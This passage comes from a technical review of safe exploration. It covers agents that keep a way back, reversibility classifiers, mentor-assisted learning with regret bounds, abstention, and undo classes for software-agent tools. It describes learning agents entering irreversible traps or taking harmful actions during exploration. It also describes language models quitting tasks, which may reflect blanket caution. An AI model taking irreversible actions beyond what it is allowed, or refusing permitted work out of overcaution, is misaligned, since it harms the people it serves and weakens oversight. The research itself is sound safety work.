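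Averaging the possible worlds into one is also a mistake. Suppose the robot with the broken vase has glue that either always works or never does, and it assigns a 30% chance to the glue working. In the averaged model, each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying is almost sure to mend the vase. In reality, its chance is 30% however often it tries.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. The algorithm therefore uses the averaged model with a correction that makes it pessimistic. For action a in state s, the correction is:

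σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

P(s′) is the unknown chance that the action leads to s′, and p(s′) is its average under the belief. The correction is zero if the agent knows what the action does, and negative otherwise. For the uncertain glue, the correction is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.42 per attempt. This penalty outweighs the 0.3 chance of success, so the algorithm treats the breakage as if no repair were possible.

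At each step, the algorithm finds the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from every state. It then picks the exploration policy that has the largest expected bonus while keeping the bound at δ or above. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again.

In the main test, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. It could measure heights from a distance, so it could often recognize a one-way slope before going down it. The table shows how much each setting reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

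| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no constraint soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A 98% constraint applied to the averaged model without the correction worked just as badly. With a 100% constraint, safe exploration was no longer possible.

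The algorithm treats the current state as home each time it plans, so the 98% guarantee applies to each plan and not to the whole expedition. An agent that took a hundred independent 2% risks would have only about a 13% chance of surviving them all. The guarantee also depends on the rover's belief being accurate. If the rover's prior makes cliffs too rare, the rover can satisfy the constraint and still drive into a crater.

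### Growing a region from a safe start

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduce computation by assuming more. Their agent already knows where each action leads, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. It doesn't know each state's safety value, which must stay at or above a threshold h. It starts in a small region that its designers know is safe and where it can travel freely. To estimate the safety of unvisited states, with error margins, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from measurements taken elsewhere.

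The region then grows in rounds. The agent classes a state s as safe if some state s′ already in the region satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible safety value of s′, d is the distance between the two states, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. If h is 0, l(s′) is 3 and L is 0.5 per meter, every state within six meters of s′ counts as safe. A safe state can join the region only if it is one step away from the region and the agent can get back from it through states it has classed as safe. The agent then looks for places where a measurement might let the region grow, takes the shortest safe route to the one it is least sure about, and measures again.

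Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and still finds the whole region it could safely explore, up to a chosen accuracy. Their proof requires the safety value to change as smoothly as the agent assumes, which would not be true if there were a narrow crevasse between two flat, well-measured spots.

They tested the method on an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 meters, with a crater in one corner. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. When they removed the requirement that the rover be able to return, it never tried to climb a slope that was too steep, but it soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. When they kept that requirement but removed the safety threshold, the rover crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. An agent needs both, because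 the floor of a crater may be safe to drive on but have no safe way out. The result is a little weaker than the theorem, because the rover used narrower error margins than the proof requires, and the researchers had to tune the statistical model to get both safety and adequate exploration.

### A second policy that learns to undo

Both methods plan over an explicit list of states, but a robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so its states can't all be listed. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) therefore trains two policies together. The forward policy learns to do the task, and the reset policy learns to bring everything back to a starting state, earning more reward the closer it gets.

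Before the agent carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, it checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action, which estimates how much reward the reset policy could still collect afterwards. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the estimated chance of getting back. When it falls below a threshold, Q_min, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over (an early abort). If the agent still hasn't returned after a set number of attempts, a person has to put things back by hand, which the paper calls a hard reset. For example, a robot may be unable to reach a puck that has fallen off the table, but a person can easily pick it up.

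In a small gridworld with states the agent couldn't leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually earned as much reward as an ordinary learner, with half the hard resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as an ordinary learner and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck.

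Q-values can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues usually trained 20 networks and compared their estimates. With only one network, the arm failed to learn its task and still needed many hard resets. Too much caution can also stop learning. In the gridworld, the agent explored efficiently only if it waited to abort until *all* the networks put the Q-value below the threshold.

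The method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Because the reset policy is meant to return the environment to its starting state, the method also rewards the agent for undoing changes that people have made, as a penalty with a starting-state baseline can.

### Guessing reversibility from the order of events

A film of a vase breaking looks wrong when it runs backwards, while a film of someone walking across a room may not. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, use this asymmetry to learn about irreversibility without anyone labeling it. From records of an agent acting at random, they learn a function h that gives each state a number and tends to rise as time passes. It maximizes

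E[h(next state) − h(current state)]

plus a term that keeps h from growing without limit. If two states follow each other equally often in both directions, h gives them the same value. If the agent often moves from one to the other but rarely back, h rises. The agent then pays a penalty proportional to any rise in h.

In a world of vases, breaking a hundred vases raised the measure about a hundred times as much as breaking one. Relative reachability, by contrast, rises less with each additional broken vase.

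The result depends on whose behavior the records describe. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending pottery, whose records would make whole vases look like the natural end state. They avoid this by recording an agent that acts at random, but such an agent may never reach the interesting parts of a complex world. The function is also not useful in a frictionless world where every motion is as likely in reverse. It can even give the same value to two states with no path between them, making an impossible return look easy.

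Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, learn from the agent's own changing behavior instead. They take two observations from the same run, shuffle them and train a neural network to guess which came first. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, compares a glass that shatters on the floor with a rubber ball that bounces back. The glass is always on the table before it is on the floor, while for the ball either order is about equally likely.

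For an action that takes the agent from s to s′, the reversibility score is the estimated probability that s comes *after* s′ when both appear in a run. It is near 0.5 for an easily reversible action and near 0 for an irreversible one. The paper proves that an exact score is at least half the chance that the agent's current policy returns to s. A score of 0.05 therefore means this policy returns at most 10% of the time, but a better policy might return every time.

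A second theorem covers the best possible policy, provided that the agent always gives every action a probability of at least ρ. If the score is below ρᴷ/2, no policy can be sure of undoing the action within K steps. This test is hardly usable when undoing an action takes many steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, one push against a wall takes 17 moves to reverse. If ρ is 0.1, the score would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to rule out a reversal of that length, which is far too small for a neural network to estimate. In practice the method relies on the network generalizing well from the runs it was trained on.

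Reversibility-aware exploration uses the score to subtract a penalty from the reward when a transition looks irreversible. Reversibility-aware control rejects any action whose score is too low and keeps drawing new ones from the policy until one passes.

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the control version on a task where a cart has to keep a pole balanced for up to 50,000 steps. An agent that chose its actions at random, with this filter set at 0.4, lasted all 50,000. Two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The network had learned only from random runs that averaged 20 steps. The result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well, because keeping the pole upright is almost the same as staying able to return to balance.

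If the threshold is too low, the agent takes irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the agent can't learn a new task. The network may also classify a reversible action as irreversible because the agent always does things in the same order. If a robot always vacuums the hall before the kitchen, that order is as certain as the order in the glass example, even though the robot could go back to the hall at any time. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose policies keep changing and stay partly random.

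### Asking someone who knows

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let the agent ask a person whether a state is reversible. Once an agent enters a state from which it can't get back to the start, every later state is irreversible too, until somebody intervenes. Each run therefore switches from reversible to irreversible at most once, and binary search can find the switch. The person labels the middle state, which settles the labels for half the run, and the search repeats on the other half. With this method, called PAINT, a run of 10,000 steps takes about 14 questions instead of 10,000.

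A classifier trained on the labels lowers the reward in states that look irreversible to below any the environment gives. It also prompts the agent to call for help when the agent seems stuck, so nobody has to watch. On simulated tasks where a robot handles objects, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an imperfect classifier can cost. If its error is never more than e, the learned policy's value is at most this far below the best:

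2e × (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε is how far the penalty is below R_min. The limit is too loose to be reassuring. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, it allows a loss of more than 200, although no policy can collect more than 100 in reward. The evidence that PAINT works comes from the experiments.

### Finding the edge by going over it

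The obvious way to learn that a state has no exit is to enter it. Eysenbach and colleagues admit that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Xie and colleagues also expect their agent to enter irreversible states while exploring. These methods reduce the number of accidents but can't be relied on to prevent the first one.

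An agent's training record can be clean even though its filter learned from damage done earlier. In one of Grinsztajn and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a field where every step on the grass leaves a permanent brown mark. With the control filter, the agent reached its goal without spoiling any grass at any point in training. But the filter had learned from an earlier agent that wandered at random and trampled the grass. The filter for the pole had likewise learned from runs in which the pole fell.

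A learner can avoid a permanent mistake only if it can find out about the danger without making the mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover sees slopes from a distance and has a prior belief about terrain. Turchetta and colleagues' learner starts in a safe region and assumes that safety changes smoothly. They note that with no prior knowledge of the safety value, nobody could ensure that every visited state is safe. Other learners can use a simulator or records of damage done by others. When no such information is available, theorists can still ask how much reward a learner must lose to permanent mistakes, but they can't guarantee that it will avoid them all.

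These sources are most useful for common, repeatable losses. A robot that has dropped enough glasses may generalize to a vase it has never touched. But there are no examples of a kind of damage that has never happened, and extrapolating smoothly from safe experience may miss it. The methods therefore have the least evidence about the unprecedented accidents that people most want to prevent.

### When the task has no way back

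A strict return constraint also rules out useful actions, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can reset from at least one of the best states it can reach. They tested a gridworld with two equally good goals, where the agent could leave only one of them, and the reset policy steered it to that one. If the goal it couldn't leave had been the only goal, an accurate reset policy would have kept the agent from ever finishing. PAINT assumes that the best policy never leaves the reversible part of the world, because otherwise a person would have to reset the environment after every success.

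Sokoban shows the difference between penalizing irreversible actions and banning them. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one, for instance because a target lies next to a wall. A learner with the exploration penalty solved virtually all of 1,000 levels, so it must have made irreversible pushes when it needed them. A filter that blocked every irreversible push would have made about half of the levels impossible.

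A penalty allows necessary steps, but it also lets the agent take harmful ones whenever the reward is high enough, including during training. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each kind of manual reset its own penalty. A robot could then risk losing a block but not a wine glass, though someone would have to list the penalties.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, argue that Grinsztajn and colleagues' classifier can overfit to one agent's habits, looks only within a fixed window of time, applies a single threshold everywhere and never undoes a bad step. To address these weaknesses, they replace it with a running estimate, for each action in each state, of how often the agent gets back to that state within K steps, and they penalize the agent when the estimate is low. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the algorithm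 also returns the agent to the previous state, a step they call a rollback.

They tested this on two standard problems, a walk along a cliff and a taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger, with 100,000 episodes for each version of the agent. A failure is a fall in the first problem and an illegal action in the second.

| Agent | Cliff: reward | Cliff: failures per episode | Taxi: reward | Taxi: failures per episode |
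|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.033 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.069 |

Rollback produced all of the improvement, and the learned estimate made things slightly worse. In the taxi problem, the full method used about 111 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions that ordinary Q-learning took. This suggests that the agent kept choosing bad actions and the simulator kept canceling them.

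The tests also provide little evidence about irreversibility. An agent that falls off this cliff loses 100 points and reappears at the start, and the taxi loses 10 points for an illegal drop-off but can keep driving. A rollback requires an environment that can restore its previous state on command, which is impossible after an irreversible step.

Newer work on safe exploration has mostly moved from preserving a way back to enforcing stated safety limits. Among the methods that Sorstkins and colleagues review, ActSafe doesn't require knowing in advance where actions lead. It learns a model of the environment with error margins, then assumes the best case within those margins when choosing what to explore and the worst case when checking safety. MASE penalizes unsafe actions before a violation happens. VELM learns formulas for the environment's behavior and allows only actions formally verified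 as safe under those formulas. All of these methods can use more realistic models than the early ones, but someone still has to say what counts as unsafe.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a reversibility check to language-model agents that call software tools, using a list, written by hand, of which tools can undo which. This avoids the circularity, because the agent doesn't have to discover that a refund can't be recalled if a person has already recorded it. The check raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task area. It often lowered the reward for stronger models, which needed less protection but still had useful actions blocked.

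## What a learner can guarantee when some mistakes are permanent

Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy that starts from the same state:

regret after T steps = expected reward of the reference policy − expected reward of the learner

Regret is usually measured against the best possible policy. Every learner has some regret, because it has to find out what works. Theorists therefore ask for regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If a learner receives at most 1 point per step and its regret is √T, it has lost 100 points after 10,000 steps (1% of the maximum) and 1,000 points after a million (0.1%). Theorists call such a learner "no-regret", although its total regret may keep growing forever.

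### Why the usual guarantees need a way back

Most no-regret algorithms try everything often enough to learn what yields high reward, which works if each mistake does limited harm. One way to limit the harm is to assume that the learner can reach every state from every other. Another is to reset the learner at the start of each episode. A proof in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a world made of many two-state parts with no path between the parts. The missing paths do no harm because each episode starts in a randomly chosen part. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) relies on a slightly looser form of the reachability assumption and leaves open whether its central result holds without it.

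*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, under a condition on the environment, a no-regret algorithm returns to exploring infinitely many times. In a world with traps (low-reward states that the learner cannot leave), this repeated exploration leads to permanent loss. Kosoy observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

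### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a small example to show that some extra assumption is unavoidable. An agent chooses between two actions it has never tried. One leads permanently to Heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where every later step gives a reward of 0.

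In world A the left action leads to Heaven, and in world B the right one does. Let p be the probability that the learner goes left. The learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the worlds, so p is the same in both. If the choice itself pays nothing, T − 1 steps remain:

regret in A = (1 − p) × (T − 1)

regret in B = p × (T − 1)

The two expected regrets add up to T − 1 whatever p is, so in at least one world the learner's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Over 1,000 steps that is 499.5 points. Choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees exactly this bound, and no algorithm can guarantee less. The learner finds out which world it is in only after it has chosen.

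A planner that discards information can face the same dilemma. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that predict only average outcomes. Suppose an episode lasts 100 time units, a crossing takes 20 and a detour takes 40. The crossing is harmless in one world, but in another, half of all crossings end in a trap with no exit and use up the whole episode. If the average prediction is the same in both worlds, the planner makes the same choice in both. Taking the detour wastes 20 units in the harmless world, while crossing takes 60 units on average in the dangerous one, 20 more than the detour.

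### A measure that hides the loss

If we compare the learner's actions only with the best actions available in the states it reaches, we find no loss in Hell, because every action there gives a reward of 0. Under the definition of regret above, the loss over 1,000 steps is 999 points. The unreachability penalty has a similar flaw, since it adds nothing after the first broken vase.

"Asymptotic optimality", a guarantee of this weaker kind, requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Even this guarantee is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent with the strong form of this property in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose any real chance of destroying itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation,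 because a real-world agent that cannot even destroy itself has lost most of its powers.

The proof assumes that near-perfect reward forever is not available in the true world. For any course of action the agent might stop trying, there is a computable world, identical to the true one so far, in which one more try would bring perfect reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every computable world must therefore keep trying everything. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries.

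An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability can decide to stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, and the agent thinks it 50% likely that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent tries it. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, and if the date comes later, it never finds out. Stopping seems sensible, but it means the agent loses the guarantee.

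### Borrowing a mentor's knowledge

Plaut and colleagues keep the demanding definition of regret and add a mentor, such as a surgeon who oversees a surgical robot. The agent can ask for help at any step, and the mentor shows what it would do in the agent's current state. The agent never observes rewards. They measure its regret against the mentor, with each following its own path from the same start, so an agent that lands in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of T − 1. They want both regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T.

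In a world with infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same state twice, so the mentor's answers have to carry over from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalization:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in s. If L is 0.5 and two states are 0.01 apart, replacing the mentor's action in one state with the mentor's action from the other changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.005. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also be good for a 3.1 mm spot. For MDPs, a similar condition limits how much this replacement can change the probabilities of the next state.

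The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through a chain of reductions. The original algorithm predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct answer after every step. The agent instead asks the mentor at about k randomly chosen steps out of T and learns only from those answers. This raises the bound on the number of wrong predictions by a factor of roughly T/k.

Next comes a familiarity check. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar states where it asked for help, and follows its prediction only if the mentor took the same action in one of them within a distance ε. Otherwise it asks. A wrong prediction that passes the check is still something the mentor did nearby, so it adds at most L × ε to the chance of catastrophe. With n the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, Plaut and colleagues set

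k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the number of wrong predictions is then at most T^(1/(2n+2)). Multiplying this by ε gives a total added risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks as T grows.

The last reduction extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's path differs from the mentor's only through these small risks, and a difference can lose the agent at most 1 point per step for T steps. Multiplying the total risk by T bounds the lost reward at T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which grows more slowly than T.

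The total risk has to shrink, not just the average risk per step, because small chances of catastrophe add up over a long run, like the exploring rover's repeated 2% risks. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore had their agent maximize the product of its chances of getting through each step. They also proved that a mentor and local generalization are not enough. If the mentor's policy can follow any pattern, then in the worst case an agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

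### The exact bound, and what it costs

The final theorem of Plaut and colleagues gives these limits, where O(…) means "at most a constant times":

regret = O(L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ))

questions = O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]))

The number d is the VC dimension of the set of policies the mentor might be following, which measures the set's complexity. σ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the next state can be concentrated on fewer possibilities. D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. This version covers two actions, and the method extends to more. Another version lets the next state be arbitrary and drops the 1/σ, but it needs a stricter measure of complexity.

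The table shows how the power of T depends on the number of dimensions, ignoring all the other factors.

| Dimensions (n) | Power of T | Share of T at a million steps | Steps until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 0.917 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

With 100 dimensions, the theorem allows the agent to keep asking questions almost all the time for longer than any machine will run. The term Dⁿ makes this worse if the agent travels far. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest giving the agent demonstrations to start from, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. I read the theorem as a proof that safe learning is possible in principle.

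The mentor has to know what to do in any state where the agent might ask, including awkward ones only the agent would have gotten into. It doesn't have to act optimally, give reasons or estimate risks. But regret is measured against the mentor, so if the mentor chooses Hell, an agent that follows it there has no regret. The agent must know which set of policies the mentor's policy belongs to, observe the state completely and measure distances exactly, though it doesn't need to know L.

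### Finite worlds and pessimistic agents

Kosoy had already obtained a regret bound in worlds with traps, for a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor would sometimes take that action. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor.

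This agent can become much better than its advisor. If the advisor picks at random among several safe actions, the agent can still learn which is best, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does about as well as its mentor. Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the bound on delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, and leaving the other constants aside, the regret bound improves on the obvious limit of one point per step only when the horizon passes about a trillion steps.

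Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many possible worlds whose states may never repeat. Their agent keeps the most likely world-models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. It tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it always defers when every option is worthless in the worst case. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the chance that it defers falls to zero.

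That performance guarantee is measured from wherever the agent has ended up, so it could hide a trap. Protection comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is simple enough to compute, the agent also considers a "doomed" model, which matches the true world until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. Experience can't rule this model out before E happens. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, causing E looks worthless. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

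1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of the doomed model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

This protects against unprecedented accidents, which methods that learn from past damage handle worst, without anyone having to describe the accident beforehand. But the theorem applies equally to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave an untried cure to the mentor, just as it would a new way of poisoning people. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to favor the one that has the higher reward. Cohen and Hutter give no efficient algorithm for the general case.

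### Learning with permission to do nothing

A mentor may not be available, especially if there are many more AI systems than supervisors. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round the agent receives an input and either commits to a policy it already has or does nothing. The payoff is always 0 for abstaining and at most 1 for committing, but the possible loss from committing has no limit. The payoff from committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at one familiar point, the origin. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the payoff from committing would have been, unlike an investor who waits for news.

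Learning is impossible if every input is too far from the familiar point. Suppose L is 1 and all 1,000 inputs lie at a distance of 1,000. Committing might pay 1 every time or −999 every time. Let q be the probability that the agent ever commits, which is the same in both worlds because the agent sees only zeros until it first commits. Its regret is at least 999q in the bad world and at least 1,000 × (1 − q) in the good one. These add up to at least 999, so in one of the worlds regret is at least 499.5, as in Heaven or Hell. More generally, if all T inputs lie at a distance of T, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

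If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, learning becomes possible. The algorithm abstains whenever an input is much farther than ln T from the origin, which is about 14 for a million rounds. Within that distance it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. With v for the variance of the noise in the rewards, Liaw and Plaut prove that

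regret = O((L + v) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T))

The last term is the regret from abstaining on remote inputs. For any fixed distribution, the share of inputs beyond ln T falls to zero as T grows, so regret grows more slowly than T. The first term has the same problem in high dimensions as the mentor theorem.

This agent still learns by making mistakes, but it limits their size. If L is 1, a commitment within 14 units of the origin can't lose more than 14 points. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, because a long enough run makes up for any particular loss. The agent's actions also don't affect later inputs, so the model contains no traps. The model deals with losses of unlimited size, which is a different problem from irreversibility.

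### Mentors, inaction and unfamiliar states in practice

The mentor theorems assume a competent mentor. This is a weaker requirement than competent supervision, because the mentor only has to act well, not spot danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions as disastrous but still be very unlikely to carry it out. This is reassuring for surgery, where experts exist, but the mentor may also be guessing in a situation that nobody has faced before.

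Doing nothing is safe for a program that drafts emails but not for a car on a winding road. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of telling 12 language models that they could quit, using 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Instructing the models to quit if they could not rule out harm raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and their responses varied widely.

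| Model | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

These results support abstention for tasks like these, but the tasks favor it because each begins with a harmless request that leaves out something important, so stopping to ask is often right. The benchmark also includes traffic control, where an agent that stops halfway could cause harm, but the averages don't separate such cases. One of the tested models, Qwen 3 32B, also scored all the models, including itself.

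A model that quits often may just be cautious everywhere, rather than able to tell which situations are unfamiliar. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues assumes an agent can do this perfectly, and they describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem. The distances between inputs also have to reflect differences in danger. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a description that puts spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together will mislead the agent.

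Suppose Heaven or Hell has two rooms whose descriptions differ by only 0.01, with the actions that lead to Heaven and Hell swapped between them. Following advice from one room leads to Hell in the other, so L must be at least 1/0.01 = 100, and the limit on regret is a hundred times what it would be with L = 1. If the agent's sensors can't tell the rooms apart, no value of L is large enough, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

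## Undoing the actions of software agents

Nobody can list the states or transition probabilities of the environment in which a software agent edits files, updates databases and sends email. But the agent's actions are often easier to undo than those of a robot that might break a vase, because much software has built-in ways to reverse actions, such as version histories, delete commands and refunds. Designers can therefore record in advance how to undo what each tool does, instead of having the agent learn reversibility from experience.

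### Inverses, copies and compensation

Some actions have an exact inverse. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of creating a file, which the agent can delete, and setting a flag, which it can unset. But even a simple change may have no available inverse. If an agent marks a support ticket "closed" without checking whether it was "open" or "on hold", the ticket looks the same afterwards in both cases. Canonaco and colleagues prove that in such cases no single recovery policy is guaranteed to restore every possible starting state, whatever resources the agent uses.

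Saving a copy of the old status before the change solves this problem. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition.

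Compensation makes up for an effect without removing it. A customer who cancels a ticket and pays a fee ends up in an acceptable position, though not the original one. Zhai and colleagues trace the idea to the saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987 for long transactions whose steps can't all be rolled back. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, have no remedy.

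The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message, because the readers may remember it. A correction is good enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained somebody's medical record. The agent would use the same tool to send both emails, so the tool's name isn't enough to determine whether a correction would work.

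### The cheapest recovery and the worst one

Canonaco and colleagues define two costs for undoing an action that can have several outcomes:

weak cost = min over recovery policies of max over outcomes of (cost of the cheapest successful run)

strong cost = min over *sure* recovery policies of max over outcomes of (cost of the most expensive run)

A recovery policy is sure if it always gets back eventually, assuming any outcome that stays possible occurs sooner or later. If the agent could act in several situations, both definitions use the most costly one.

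The weak cost covers every outcome of the action but assumes that the recovery goes smoothly. The cost of undoing the shopping agent's order is 3 before the item ships and 12 afterwards, so the weak cost is 12. The strong cost is unbounded. Canonaco and colleagues don't use an average cost because their models contain no probabilities.

Researchers tested 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. They found a possible recovery for 900 actions, but a finite worst-case cost for only 383. For another 506, nearly all from a single problem, the recovery policy they found was sure to work but had no limit on its cost. They proved 158 actions irreversible and could not classify the other 813. These problems come with complete models, which an agent on the open web doesn't have.

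### Five classes and an approval gate

Waghmare and Sufi replace the missing model with a written record for each tool. The record assigns the tool to one of five classes, on the assumption that a call to it does what the agent asked.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a database record | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
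| R2, compensable | A known step with a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Sending content to outsiders | Never act without approval |

A budget for R2 actions should use the strong cost, since the weak cost may be much lower than the actual cost. By that standard, the shopping agent's order belongs in R3, even though its weak cost is only 12.

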